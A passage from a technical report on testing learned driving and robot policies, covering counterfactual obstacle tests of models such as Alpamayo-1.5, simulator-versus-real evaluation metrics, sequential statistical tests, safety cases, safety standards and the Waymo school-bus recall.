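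These were single plans, so the model might have corrected itself as the car got closer. To check, the researchers ran it in closed loop in AlpaSim. They placed a stopped car 40 metres ahead in 24 reconstructed scenes and compared each run with one in the unedited scene. Front collisions rose from about a quarter of runs to about four-fifths, an increase of 54.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 33.3 to 75.0). The moving car could have stopped in time by braking gently, at no more than 1.4 m/s².

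In a stricter test, the researchers took a car that was already driving ahead in the recording and stopped it at a point on its recorded path, so they didn't have to insert anything. In 24 scenes, the tested car had to brake to avoid it. The tested car slowed by about 2 metres per second compared with the run where the other car kept moving, but still hit the stopped car in 13 of the 24 scenes.

To find out what the plan depended on instead, the researchers removed or replaced one input at a time in 120 recorded drives. Removing the car's motion history changed the planned distance roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. Swapping the written explanation for one from another scene had the smallest effect. This comparison is weaker evidence than the matched pairs, because how far a car travels in six seconds depends mainly on its speed, so losing that information would badly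 affect any sensible planner.

In 273 real scenes, the planned distance had a correlation of 0.65 with the car's speed and 0.01 with the distance to the nearest obstacle in its path. This result also needs careful interpretation, because most of these obstacles were cars parked at the kerb, and the tested car did not need to brake for them. A careful human driver might have produced similar correlations.

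### Steering the path generator

Alpamayo-1.5 generates a path by flow matching. It starts with random numbers and turns them into a path in a series of small steps, with a network supplying the direction of each step. Cercola and colleagues left the network unchanged but added a push at every step:

new path = current path + step size × network's direction − strength × gradient of E

E is a penalty that grows as the path extends beyond a safe stopping point, which the researchers calculated from the obstacle's true position and size. The gradient of E points in the direction that increases the penalty fastest, so subtracting it moves the path towards stopping in time.

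With the push, the share of paths that entered the obstacle fell from 58.1% to 14.5% at the original sites and from 65.0% to 6.0% at the new ones. In all the remaining cases at the original sites, the obstacle was 8 metres away, a distance at which a car or truck left too little room to stop, so about a quarter of the original failures were probably unavoidable. In the stricter AlpaSim test, collisions fell from 13 of 24 to none.

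The researchers conclude that the path generator could already produce safe braking. The steering test alone does not fully establish this, because a strong enough intervention could make almost any generator output a stop. Better evidence is that, without steering, the model already produced plans that braked almost to a stop in many of the 8-metre scenes. The generator could therefore produce braking, but the obstacle did not trigger it early enough.

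The steering test used the obstacle's exact position, which a real car does not receive, so it could diagnose the failure but not repair it. When the researchers estimated the position from the model's internal values instead, they cut failures at the new CARLA sites from 65.0% to 11.7%. The estimates did not carry over to AlpaSim's images. Even after retraining on those images, the estimator separated vehicles from empty road better than it separated stopped cars from moving ones. The probe's score of 0.998 likewise shows only that it could tell an obstacle from an empty road, which is easier than recognising that the car ahead has stopped.

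### Why detection before a crash is weaker evidence

Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) reached a similar diagnosis using a different method in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*. They tested DiffusionDrive and SparseDrive, two end-to-end models that detect objects as an intermediate step. The models drove in NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop simulator that stages collisions in scenes rebuilt from real recordings. The model had detected the other vehicle before the collision in 95.9% of DiffusionDrive's collisions and 95.8% of SparseDrive's.

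"Detected" means that the model's recall for that vehicle was at least 0.5 while it was 5 to 35 metres away. A vehicle could therefore count as detected even if the model missed it half the time, possibly in the frames that mattered most. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 lowered DiffusionDrive's figure only from 97.8% to 89.3%, so the conclusion does not depend much on the threshold. The researchers' breakdown for DiffusionDrive shows a larger problem with the conclusion.

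| Scenario | Detected, crash | Detected, no crash | Missed, crash | Missed, no crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary vehicle | 6.8% | 82.9% | 0.0% | 10.2% |
| Oncoming vehicle | 52.5% | 41.7% | 4.5% | 1.2% |
| Vehicle from the side | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All runs | 27.8% | 65.3% | 1.2% | 5.7% |

The model detected the other vehicle in about 96% of the crashes, which is unsurprising because it detected the vehicle in 93% of all runs. It crashed in 30% of the runs where it detected the vehicle and 17% of the runs where it missed it. Detection did not cause the extra crashes; most of the misses involved stationary vehicles, which the model usually avoided anyway.

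Detecting a vehicle is also weak evidence that the model estimated its speed and direction correctly. This method would still record a planning failure if the model detected a car from the side but placed it in the wrong lane, or if no planner could have avoided the collision.

An intervention changes one thing and measures what happens, so it is less exposed to these problems. Seyam and colleagues also generated 50 dangerous scenes for each model, each with a safe escape path, and retrained only the planning layers on a mixture of these scenes and ordinary driving. DiffusionDrive's collision rate fell from 37.5% to 19.2%, and SparseDrive's from 28.0% to 12.2%. Many of the collisions were therefore preventable without better perception, though better perception might also have prevented some of them, as in the earlier example where replacing either of two modules was enough.

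### Information that the model may not use

A probe shows that information is present in a model's internal values, but the model may never use it. Cercola and colleagues acknowledge this and treat their probes only as evidence that the information is available. To test whether the model uses it, a researcher has to change those values and check whether the plan changes too.

Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, studied three models that receive lists of vehicles instead of camera images. They trained probes to read where another vehicle would be one to four seconds later, and where the tested car planned to go. Then they altered the internal values for one vehicle so that its predicted position changed. The tested car's plan, as read by the probe, changed in 36 of 59, 37 of 58 and 40 of 64 cases, so the models used these predictions at least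 some of the time. A tester repeating the experiment should also make random changes of the same size, to check that the plan responds to the predicted position and not just to any disturbance.

Their crash analysis also points to a different fault from the one in Alpamayo-1.5. In the model trained to imitate recorded drivers, the probe's signal for the vehicle about to be hit became clear only in the last second before the collision. Probe results pooled across all moments could suggest that the information was available, even though it came too late to help.

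The explanations that some models write may also be poor evidence of why they chose a plan. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) rewrote these explanations in four models and measured how much the plan changed. For example, they changed "stop to yield to the pedestrian" to a statement that the path was clear. Because any change in wording might disturb the plan a little, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning. The remaining effect was small compared with that of blanking the cameras.

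*CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports that Alpamayo-1.5 planned nearly identical paths whether its explanation called for emergency braking, turning or hard acceleration. *ReactBench-AD* found that explanations had some effect on the same model. When an obstacle was visible, an explanation written for that scene led to fewer collisions than one written for the same scene without the obstacle. An investigator therefore cannot assume that a car braked, or failed to brake, for the reason given in its model's explanation.

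### Whether inserted objects look real

A model might fail to brake for an inserted obstacle because the obstacle looks fake. To address this objection, *ReactBench-AD* pairs real photographs with copies that add a computer-generated pedestrian or car to the path the recorded car had driven. Each copy differs from its original only in the pixels of the object and its shadow. An ordinary object detector found the inserted objects in 99.3% of the front-camera images.

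They scored the model's plan for the edited scene and its plan for the original scene against each inserted object. The plan for the original scene shows what would have happened if the model had ignored the object. The table gives the percentage-point increase in safe plans for scenes in which the recorded car would have reached the object in two seconds.

| Model | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
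|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 17.6 | 28.8 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 12.3 | 22.4 |
| DriveWAM | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| AutoVLA | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| SimWAM | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| ReCogDrive | 0.4 | 1.9 |

The two Alpamayo models were at a disadvantage here because these scenes came from an unfamiliar set of cameras. On NVIDIA's own recordings, Alpamayo 1.5 gained 35.7 points for a standing pedestrian, but 62% of its plans were still unsafe. Its failures also had more than one cause. In its explanations, the model usually wrote that it should slow down or stop for an inserted pedestrian, but it described an inserted car as stationary only a third of the time, which suggests that it often missed the danger.

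The researchers then retrained only ReCogDrive's path generator on edited scenes. In a third of the training examples, the objects were beside the path and the correct response was to drive on, so the model could not learn to brake whenever a scene looked edited. Averaged over all distances and objects, the gain in safe plans rose from 0.5 to 41.4 points.

They also tested the retrained model on 308 images with a nearly stationary vehicle ahead, and changed only the speed that the model received. The share of safe plans rose from 6.8% to 54.2%. The images were unedited, so strange-looking objects cannot explain the result. The image-processing layers had not changed, so they must already have carried enough information for the model to brake for real vehicles.

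In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) made the opposite edit, erasing real pedestrians from photographs. Across six models, they examined the 787 cases where the plan made with the pedestrian erased would have come within a metre of that person. Restoring the pedestrian produced genuine avoidance in only 15 cases (1.9%). Most of the 787 cases used an invented speed for a car that had been standing still, but the result was similar at recorded speeds, with one avoidance in 53 cases.

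Erasing an object also leaves traces in the image. Yang and colleagues pasted the same kind of repair onto empty road and found that it had 5 to 17% of the effect of removing a pedestrian. They also darkened the images to imitate night, which should not have altered the correct plan. In most scenes, darkening changed the plan more than removing the pedestrian did. Without such a control, a tester could mistake general sensitivity to image changes for a response to the pedestrian.

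The direction of a change in the plan also matters. Among the 121 cases at recorded speeds where the pedestrian clearly changed the plan, the car gained clearance in 43 and lost it in 42. *ExceptionDrive* (2026) describes the same problem with inserted hazards, where some models changed their plans a lot but swerved the wrong way or not far enough.

These studies cover about a dozen models, and several studies test the same ones, especially Alpamayo-1.5 and AutoVLA. None tested a commercial robotaxi's software. Cercola and colleagues ran smaller tests on two other models, Senna and VaVAM. Senna chose to slow down or stop in 12% of scenes whether or not there was a hazard. VaVAM's planned paths entered obstacles less often than Alpamayo-1.5's, but in closed loop it collided at the same rate and usually left the road. The weak response to hazards is therefore not unique to Alpamayo-1.5, but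 only that model has undergone all three tests.

### Tracing a planner's bias to its training data

When tests suggest that the fault is in planning, engineers still need to know what the planner learned incorrectly. *PlanT 2.0* makes this easier to study because it receives the true list of objects from the CARLA simulator instead of images. Perception errors therefore cannot cause its failures, and a tester can move one object without redrawing the scene.

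One end-to-end driving model swerved around roadworks even after its developers had moved the roadworks to the opposite lane. When they removed the traffic cones and left the warning sign, it drove straight at the sign. In another test, they turned the car by 10 to 15 degrees while it waited behind an obstacle with traffic approaching, and the model's planned speed jumped as if the road were clear.

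The developers trace this to the rule-based driver that produced the training data. That driver pulled out only when the road was clear, so the car's angle became a reliable sign that it was safe to go. The explanation is plausible, and adding training examples with the car at other angles reduced the effect. The developers expect camera-based models trained on the same data to have similar biases, but they did not test any.

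*CorrectAD* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) automates the search for a cause with the language model GPT-4o. Given the camera images and the planned path, GPT-4o classifies the cause of the failure as foreground, background or weather, then describes it in more detail. The system uses this description to generate new training scenes. On 27 failures, GPT-4o's classifications matched human experts' labels about 92% of the time.

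Agreement with experts does not establish the cause, because the experts also judged from the images. In one published example, the answers attribute the failure to a slippery road that reduced the car's grip. But in this test, a failure meant that the planned path came too close to a recorded object. The test did not involve tyres, so grip could not have contributed.

Training on the new scenes still reduced the UniAD model's failures from 22 to 14 over three rounds, including four new ones. This shows that scenes resembling past failures are useful for training, but they could be useful even if the stated causes were wrong. To test whether rain caused a failure, a developer could render the same scene in dry weather and leave everything else unchanged. If the planned path still hits the other car, the rain was not the cause.

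## Testing learned policies on robot arms and drones

A robot arm has to touch the objects it works with, whereas a car's safety depends mostly on avoiding contact. Whether the arm lifts a can or knocks it over may depend on a few millimetres, on friction or on where the can's weight lies, and simulators reproduce all of these poorly. Learned policies are the networks that turn camera images into movements. Many also follow written instructions, so one policy may perform many tasks, with a different success rate for each. Testers can compare cars with a shared human accident rate, but they have no such rate for robot arms.

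Real trials of robot arms and drones are easier to arrange than trials on public roads because they usually put little at risk. But someone has to put the objects back after each trial, and laboratories own few robots. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, give 10 to 60 trials per setting as the usual range. *RoboArena* (2025) describes 17 tasks and 44 trials per policy as typical, which is fewer than three trials per task. *X2Real* (2026) points out that developers also have to compare many training set-ups and saved versions of a policy. Many developers therefore want to make these comparisons in simulation, which is only useful if the simulator's results match those of real robots.

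### Checking a simulator against real trials

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, built SIMPLER, a set of physics simulations of two common robot set-ups. They replayed recorded commands and adjusted the simulated joints until the simulated hand followed the real hand's path. They also put a photograph of the real background behind the simulated objects and copied real textures onto the objects. They wanted the simulator to rank policies correctly, but did not expect it to reproduce each policy's exact success rate.

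This example uses invented success rates to show how to score such a ranking.

| Policy | Real robot | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 70% | 50% |
| B | 60% | 40% | 70% |
| C | 55% | 45% | 30% |

Each simulator puts one pair in the wrong order, so both have a Spearman rank correlation of 0.5. But Simulator 1 swaps two policies that are almost equally good, while Simulator 2 ranks B above a much better policy. Li and colleagues introduced the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) to account for the size of such errors. For each policy, the tester finds the largest real difference between it and any policy that the simulator ranked on the wrong side of it, then averages these differences, so a lower score is better. Simulator 1 scores (0 + 0.05 + 0.05)/3, or about 0.03, and Simulator 2 scores (0.20 + 0.20 + 0)/3, or about 0.13.

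The other common measure, Pearson correlation, shows how closely the real and simulated rates follow a straight line. When all the policies are about equally good, it can change a lot by chance. None of these three measures shows whether the simulated success rates match the real ones. A simulator that halved every policy's rate would get a perfect score on all of them. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), which tests policies for a surgical robot, therefore adds the mean bias error, the average of simulated rate minus real rate. This average can still hide large errors, because a rate 20 points too high cancels one 20 points too low.

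For six policy versions on three kinds of task, SIMPLER's results had an average Pearson correlation of 0.924 with the real results and an MMRV of 0.056. An open-loop measure, which ranked the same policies by how closely they matched recorded actions, had a correlation of 0.308 and an MMRV of 0.375. The whole study covered about 1,500 trials.

The simulator's appearance mattered more for some policies than for others. One policy, Octo-Base, never succeeded at a task with the simulator's original robot arm, but succeeded in 29.3% of runs after the researchers adjusted the arm's colours. They then wrapped a real arm in gift paper and found that Octo-Base was more sensitive to the arm's appearance than another policy was. *AutoEval* (2025) later found that automated trials on a real robot matched human-run trials more closely than SIMPLER did.

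### Testing policies in generated video

Simulating the physics of every object takes a lot of work, so developers have turned to the generative world models described earlier. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team adapted its video model Veo to a two-armed robot. The policy receives images from four cameras and chooses its next movements. Veo then generates the images that would follow, and the cycle repeats for eight seconds. People then judge whether the robot completed the task.

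The team compared eight versions of a policy on five tasks, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Veo ranked the versions accurately, but the success rates it predicted were too low. The team also edited the starting images to add new backgrounds, distracting toys or unfamiliar objects, and rebuilt those scenes on real tables. For the best version, Veo correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would hurt performance the most and distracting toys the least. The MMRV was 0.06 and the Pearson correlation was 0.86, but with so few kinds of change, a correlation that high could occur by chance. The study included more than 1,600 real trials.

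The videos also showed how the policy failed. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the robot reached for a familiar banana instead.

*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested eight publicly available policies in 4,186 runs of 30 seconds each, generated by a video model. The results correlated closely with the RoboArena leaderboard, which ranks policies by trials on real robots (Pearson 0.989, Spearman 0.970). Together, the runs took 100 hours on one data-centre graphics chip. A vision-language model scored each run from 0 to 5 for progress, because with pass-or-fail scoring, a run would count as the policy's failure whenever the video model made an object vanish. The drawback is that an average progress score doesn't show how often a policy completes its task.

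High correlations can coexist with wrong success rates. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *ProWorld*, compared generated and real results for three policies on four tasks. Their first model had a Pearson correlation of 0.93, but the line that best fitted its results was:

generated success rate = 0.76 × real success rate + 18.41

On that line, a policy that always failed would appear to succeed 18% of the time. The model had learned mainly from successful demonstrations, so it sometimes turned a missed grasp into a successful lift. After the researchers added failed attempts from a physics simulator to the training data, the 18% figure dropped to about 11%. The correlation rose only to 0.95, so a tester who looked only at the correlation would hardly have noticed the improvement. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same shortage of failures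 by altering the movements in successful recordings and rewarding the model for plausible results.

Other models instead underestimate success rates. In *PrimeSim* (2026), a comparison model underestimated the three best of eight policies by 12 to 18 percentage points, which matters because developers usually have to choose between good policies. PrimeSim's own model ranked all eight correctly, with an average error of 2.8 points. However, the reference success rates came from another simulator, not a real robot, and ranged from 29% to 85%. Policies that differ this much are easier to rank than successive versions of one policy. *DreamTrue* (2026) also used a simulator as its reference. Its model had an average bias of only 0.42 points but a typical error of 7.08, because its overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled out.

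### Why task success does not measure safety

A robot can complete its task and still cause harm. The Gemini Robotics team looked for such cases by using the video model Veo to generate scenes containing a hazard, which they paired with ambiguous instructions. When told to close a laptop, the simulated robot closed it on a pair of scissors, which could have broken the screen. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", it touched a person's hand on the way. The team then saw the same behaviour from a real robot with props.

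These tests are a form of falsification, so they show that the policy can behave dangerously but not how often it would do so in a home. They also don't show how many dangers Veo missed. Veo has difficulty with contact and small objects, and in one video an object appeared from nowhere. A video doesn't record how hard a gripper pressed on someone's hand. If a world model turns missed grasps into successful lifts, it might also show a robot holding a glass that it would really have dropped.

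Testers therefore need a separate safety requirement, such as keeping the gripper at least 5 centimetres from any hand, and should report violations separately from task success. Ordinary trials are too few to show that violations are rare. Under the 3/n rule from the section on failure rates, 60 trials without a violation show only that the violation rate is probably below 5% per trial.

### What 20 trials can settle

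Suppose policy A succeeds in 16 of 20 real trials and policy B in 12 of 20. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the policies are equally good. It keeps the totals of 28 successes and 12 failures fixed and divides them at random between the policies. A gets 16 or more successes in 15% of these divisions, and so does B, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.30. A may well be better, but these trials are weak evidence of it. Even 18 successes against 12 would give a p-value of about 0.06. If the true success rates were 80% and 60%, a tester would need roughly 80 to 90 trials per policy for an 80% chance of getting a p-value below 0.05.

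Adding trials and retesting until the result is significant is invalid, because each test is another chance of a false positive. Applying a standard test at the 5% level five times, at evenly spaced points as trials accumulate, raises the overall chance of a false positive to about 14%.

Sequential tests account for repeated checks of the results as trials accumulate. In STEP, a method Snyder and colleagues introduced in 2025, the tester first sets a maximum number of trials and an accepted risk of a wrong conclusion, such as 5%. A program spreads this risk over the possible stopping points and calculates which results would justify stopping at each one. In a towel-folding task, two policies succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials. STEP would have settled the comparison after 19 to 23 trials per policy, depending on the maximum set beforehand. For two policies that put a carrot on a plate in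 68% and 76% of trials, 100 trials per policy were not enough to settle the comparison.

Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extended sequential testing to partial credit with a method called N-SCORE. It starts with an evidence value of 1 and updates it after each pair of trials:

new value = old value × (1 + s × (new policy's score − old policy's score))

The scores run from 0 to 1. The method sets s, also between 0 and 1, using only earlier trials. The tester concludes that the new policy is better once the value reaches 20. If the new policy is no better, the chance that the value ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

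If s stays at 0.5, each pair in which only the new policy succeeds multiplies the value by 1.5. Eight such pairs bring it to 25.6, provided the old policy never wins a pair. With partial credit, scores of 0.75 and 0.25 multiply the value by 1.25 even though neither policy finishes the task. On existing test data, N-SCORE needed up to 70% fewer trials than methods with a fixed number of trials, and up to 50% fewer than sequential methods that count only successes. But a policy with a higher average progress score may still finish fewer tasks, so the tester has to decide which measure matters.

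Ranking several policies is harder than comparing two, because six policies form 15 pairs and each comparison could go wrong. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) divides the accepted risk of a wrong ranking among the pairs. Once it settles a pair, it passes that pair's share to those still undecided. It can also use simulated results to give more of the risk to pairs that look easy to separate. A misleading simulator wastes real trials but does not raise the accepted risk. AnyRank needed up to 50% fewer real trials than earlier methods with similar guarantees. These guarantees cover only the conditions that the trials sample, so a ranking from one laboratory kitchen may not hold in another.

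### Combining many simulated trials with a few real ones

A tester can also use real trials to correct a simulated success rate. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this with a method called SureSim. In its simplest form, the estimate is:

estimated real score = average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) in paired trials

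Suppose a policy succeeds in 70% of 1,000 simulated trials. The tester then runs 60 other trials both in simulation and on the real robot, and the policy succeeds in 65% of them in simulation but only 50% in reality. Subtracting this 15-point difference from 70% gives an estimated real-world success rate of 55%.

Running more simulations reduces the uncertainty in the first term but not in the correction, which depends on the 60 pairs. The method therefore helps only if the differences within pairs vary less than the real scores do. If real and simulated scores vary equally, their correlation across trials must exceed 0.5. A simulator can rank policies correctly and still fail this condition, because it can get each policy's average score right without predicting which objects the policy will drop.

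In experiments with one robot arm and about 120 objects, SureSim saved more than 25% of real trials for a policy whose paired real and simulated results had a correlation of 0.72, and more than 20% for another policy with a correlation of 0.59. When the researchers left out one difficult starting position, the second policy's correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulations saved no real trials. A tester should therefore measure the correlation on a small batch of pairs before running thousands of simulations.

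### Drones and mobile robots

Drones have their own difficulties, such as gusts of wind and weak satellite positioning. In *AutonomyLens*, Agrawal, Garapati and Zhang (2026) propose using language models to organise simulated drone tests. A developer describes a goal, and a language model drafts a scenario covering the mission, the surroundings and possible disruptions to the flight. The software then converts the scenario into commands for a particular simulator and records the drone's behaviour alongside the changing conditions. A language model uses this record to suggest explanations and further tests.

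Agrawal and colleagues give the example of a drone that searches a forested canyon for a missing person and loses sight of them near dense foliage, just as the wind picks up and the satellite signal weakens. The proposed follow-up tests include stronger gusts, a different path for the person and an earlier loss of signal. To find the cause, a tester would also need pairs of tests that are identical except that one leaves out the gusts, the signal loss or the foliage. AutonomyLens is an early design, and Agrawal and colleagues report no test results. They warn that language models may produce unfounded explanations for failures with several causes, so developers should check each explanation against the recorded evidence. They also leave open how to choose the next test on a limited budget.

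Han, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems*, developed a method that a robot can use to diagnose its own perception faults, even without a second sensor. It works in four steps:

1. List the possible faults, and use trials of each one to learn how it affects simple checks, such as image sharpness or the number of recognisable points.
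2. Predict the results of these checks under each fault, given the robot's position and movement.
3. Compare the predictions with the actual results, and update the probability of each fault.
4. Choose a movement for which the faults predict clearly different results, and repeat.

The third step uses Bayes' rule:

new probability of a fault = old probability × likelihood of the result under that fault / sum of the same product over all faults

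Suppose a drone's camera finds few recognisable points, and the cause is equally likely to be a damaged lens or a dark wall. Looking at the same wall again doesn't help, because either cause would give the same result. The drone therefore turns towards a bright area, where the points should return with a probability of 90% if the wall was the problem but only 10% if the lens is damaged. If they return, the probability that the wall was the cause rises from 50% to 90%.

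To choose a movement, the method predicts the results under each fault and under normal operation, then adds up the differences between each pair of predictions. It gives more weight to the likelier faults and subtracts a penalty for straying too far from the planned path.

Han and colleagues tested this on a simulated one-camera spacecraft near an asteroid. They simulated three faults: unexpected rotation, a broken lens and poor lighting. Every method they compared, including a set of fixed thresholds, identified severe faults within 0.4 seconds. Only the version that chose its own movements identified all three faults when they were mild.

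The method assumes that only one fault is present at a time and that it is on the list. If the real cause is missing from the list, the probabilities still add up to 100%, so the robot could become confident in a wrong diagnosis. The simulated spacecraft located itself by matching known points on the asteroid, without a neural network. Before the method could diagnose a learned detector that misses people in grey coats, engineers would have to discover that weakness, add it to the list and collect examples of it.

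## Judging whether the evidence is enough to release or update a system

Before releasing a system, a developer has to turn many different test results into one decision. The usual tool is a safety case, a written argument that the system is safe enough for a particular use. It consists of claims about the system, evidence for each claim, and an explanation of why the evidence supports the claim. For example, a detector may have found all 10,000 pedestrians in a test. That result supports a claim about pedestrians in a city only if the developer can argue that the 10,000 resemble the people the car will encounter there.

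### A short safety case for a retrained detector

Suppose the braking car's detector used to miss people in grey coats, and the developer has retrained it with more images of them. The main claim is that the car with the new detector will fail to brake in time for at most one pedestrian in a million in its operating domain. Five narrower claims support it.

| Claim | Evidence | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
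| The detector reports pedestrians before the car is 31.25 metres away | Open-loop tests on approaches recorded at a steady speed | Too few recordings to reveal rare misses |
| The rest of the car responds correctly to the new detector's output | Closed-loop simulation, including runs on the car's own computer | Simulated images may lead to different detections |
| Simulated results hold on the road | The same scenarios on a track | Few scenarios |
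| Retraining has not introduced new dangerous failures | Falsification, and scenarios that earlier versions failed | The search covers only what the simulator can produce |
| The remaining failures are rare enough | Random or importance sampling | The assumed frequency of each scenario |

The last claim is the hardest to support. If the detector reports every pedestrian in time across 10,000 recorded approaches, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 in 10,000, which is 300 times the limit. Simulation can provide many more approaches, but then the last claim depends on the third. If the detector misses people wearing a kind of clothing that appears in neither the recordings nor the simulator, none of the tests supporting these claims will reveal it.

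Doubts about individual claims add up. If the five claims are independent and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only about 77%.

Because of these gaps, the safety case needs a sixth claim, that the developer will notice failures after release and respond in time. The evidence for this claim is a monitoring system and a rule for when to restrict or stop the cars. Waymo similarly uses its published crash rates as a check after release, and uses its safety case to judge whether its software is ready.

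### What to test again after retraining

When engineers change a line of hand-written code, they can trace which other parts of the program use it. Retraining can change every adjustable value in a network, so adding images of grey coats to the training data might also affect how a detector responds to cyclists at dusk. The developer therefore has to repeat all the detector's tests, including those for groups of people and conditions the retraining was not meant to affect.

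The developer must also repeat the closed-loop tests, because the planner may be tuned to the old detector's errors, and collect new data for any perception error model. If the new network is larger or runs differently on the chip, the developer must measure its processing time again. Measurements of the brakes and tyres remain valid, but earlier comparisons of real and simulated images may not, since AETHER's rendered images affected each network differently.

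The developer should compare the old and new versions scenario by scenario. Suppose the old version fails 40 of 10,000 scenarios and the new one fails 30. The new version might have fixed 25 failures and introduced 15. If fixes and new failures were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 15% of the time, so the improvement could be due to chance. The developer should investigate the 15 new failures either way, because some may be more severe than the 25 that were fixed.

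Developers usually keep a regression suite, a set of scenarios, many of them past failures, that every new version must pass. The suite is good at catching known faults that return, but engineers gradually tune the system to it. When a version fails a scenario, they add similar training images or adjust a threshold until it passes. Every released version then has a perfect score, so the score is little help in estimating how often the car fails elsewhere.

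A test suite can understate a system's failure rate even if nobody trains on the suite. Suppose a developer tests 20 candidate networks on 500 scenarios and picks the best. If every network has a true failure rate of 2%, each should fail about ten scenarios. But if their results vary independently, the best will typically fail only about five, and the developer will report about half the true failure rate.

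Held-out scenarios reduce the risk of approving a version that engineers have fitted to the regression suite. A separate team keeps these scenarios from the engineers who train the network and reports only the overall result. The team should hold out whole drives or districts, because neighbouring frames from one drive are nearly identical. If a version passes 99.8% of the regression suite but only 98% of comparable held-out scenarios, the engineers have probably fitted it to the suite.

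Each time a team uses a held-out set, its engineers learn a little about which changes raise the score. Once they have examined a failure in detail, the scenario belongs in the regression suite, and the held-out set needs a new one to replace it. Held-out scenarios also don't cover situations that nobody has recorded or imagined.

### What the standards and the UN regulation cover

Four documents shape how developers make these arguments. The first two come from the international standards body ISO, the third comes from the American organisation UL Standards & Engagement, and the fourth is a United Nations regulation.

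| Document | Status | Learned components | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Standard published in 2022 | Hazards caused by a system's limitations when nothing has broken | Accepted as evidence if the developer can justify the models |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Specification published in December 2024 | Requirements, training data, testing and a safety argument for the component itself | Covers both virtual and physical tests |
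| UL 4600 | Third edition published in 2023 | Part of a safety case for the whole system | The safety case must justify relying on the tools |
| UN regulation on automated driving systems | Draft scheduled for a vote in June 2026 | Requirements for the whole system, learned or not | Manufacturers must show that their simulations are credible |

ISO 21448 matters for learned components because it covers hazards that arise without a fault. Older safety standards concentrate on faults, such as a broken sensor or a software bug, but a detector that misses people in grey coats may have neither. The standard calls this kind of weakness a functional insufficiency, and the situation that exposes it a triggering condition. It classifies scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers have to make the known hazardous scenarios safe and search for unknown ones. They also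 decide how much remaining risk is acceptable, so two companies can follow the standard and test to different limits.

ISO/PAS 8800 deals with the learned component more directly. For the retrained detector, a developer following it would record what the new images were meant to fix, whether they cover the operating domain, and how the detector's requirements follow from the car's requirements. "PAS" stands for publicly available specification, a preliminary document that ISO must replace or withdraw within six years.

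UL 4600 requires a safety case and an independent assessment of it, but doesn't set a pass mark or prescribe specific tests. It also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements that can show that a claim in the safety case is false. For the claim that a car stops for school buses, one indicator would be the number of times a car passes a stopped bus per thousand encounters.

The ISO and UL documents are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, whereas a UN regulation is binding in countries that apply it. The draft UN regulation combines an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, an assessment of its safety case, physical tests, and monitoring of cars in service. Its assessment of simulations follows the same approach as the credibility guidelines described earlier.

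In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate them and order recalls. Much of the oversight therefore happens after release, as it did with the behavior of Waymo's cars around school buses.

### The Waymo school-bus recall

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus that was letting children off. It then drove around the front of the bus and past its extended stop arm, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025). NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week at the time, and NHTSA considered it likely that similar incidents had already happened.

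Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. Waymo's cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. As a result, a car stopping or stopped for a school bus could wrongly classify itself as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

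Waymo's engineers identified this behaviour in October. The company decided on 30 October to issue a fix outside its normal schedule and installed it on all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It filed the recall on 10 December and reported 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

On this account, two parts of the software together caused the fault. The priority-vehicle feature had caused no such behaviour before the new prediction method was added, and a wrong prediction would have done less harm if the software had given more weight to staying still for a school bus. The fix changed that weighting. The recall report doesn't specify whether the prediction method was a neural network, so the case is not clear evidence about learned components, but it does show why changing one module requires retesting the others in closed loop.

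A school-bus test that ended when the car stopped would also have missed this fault. If the car stops at time t₁ and the bus switches off its signals at t₂, the requirement for the car's speed v, in metres per second, could be:

G[t₁,t₂] (v(t) < 0.1)

The test then has to continue until t₂, however long the bus waits.

Austin ISD (2025), the school district in Austin, Texas, wrote to Waymo on 20 November. It had recorded 19 violations since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Five of the 19 occurred after 5 November, when Waymo assured the district that software updates were in place. Some of the cars involved in those five may not have had the updates yet, because installation continued until 17 November.

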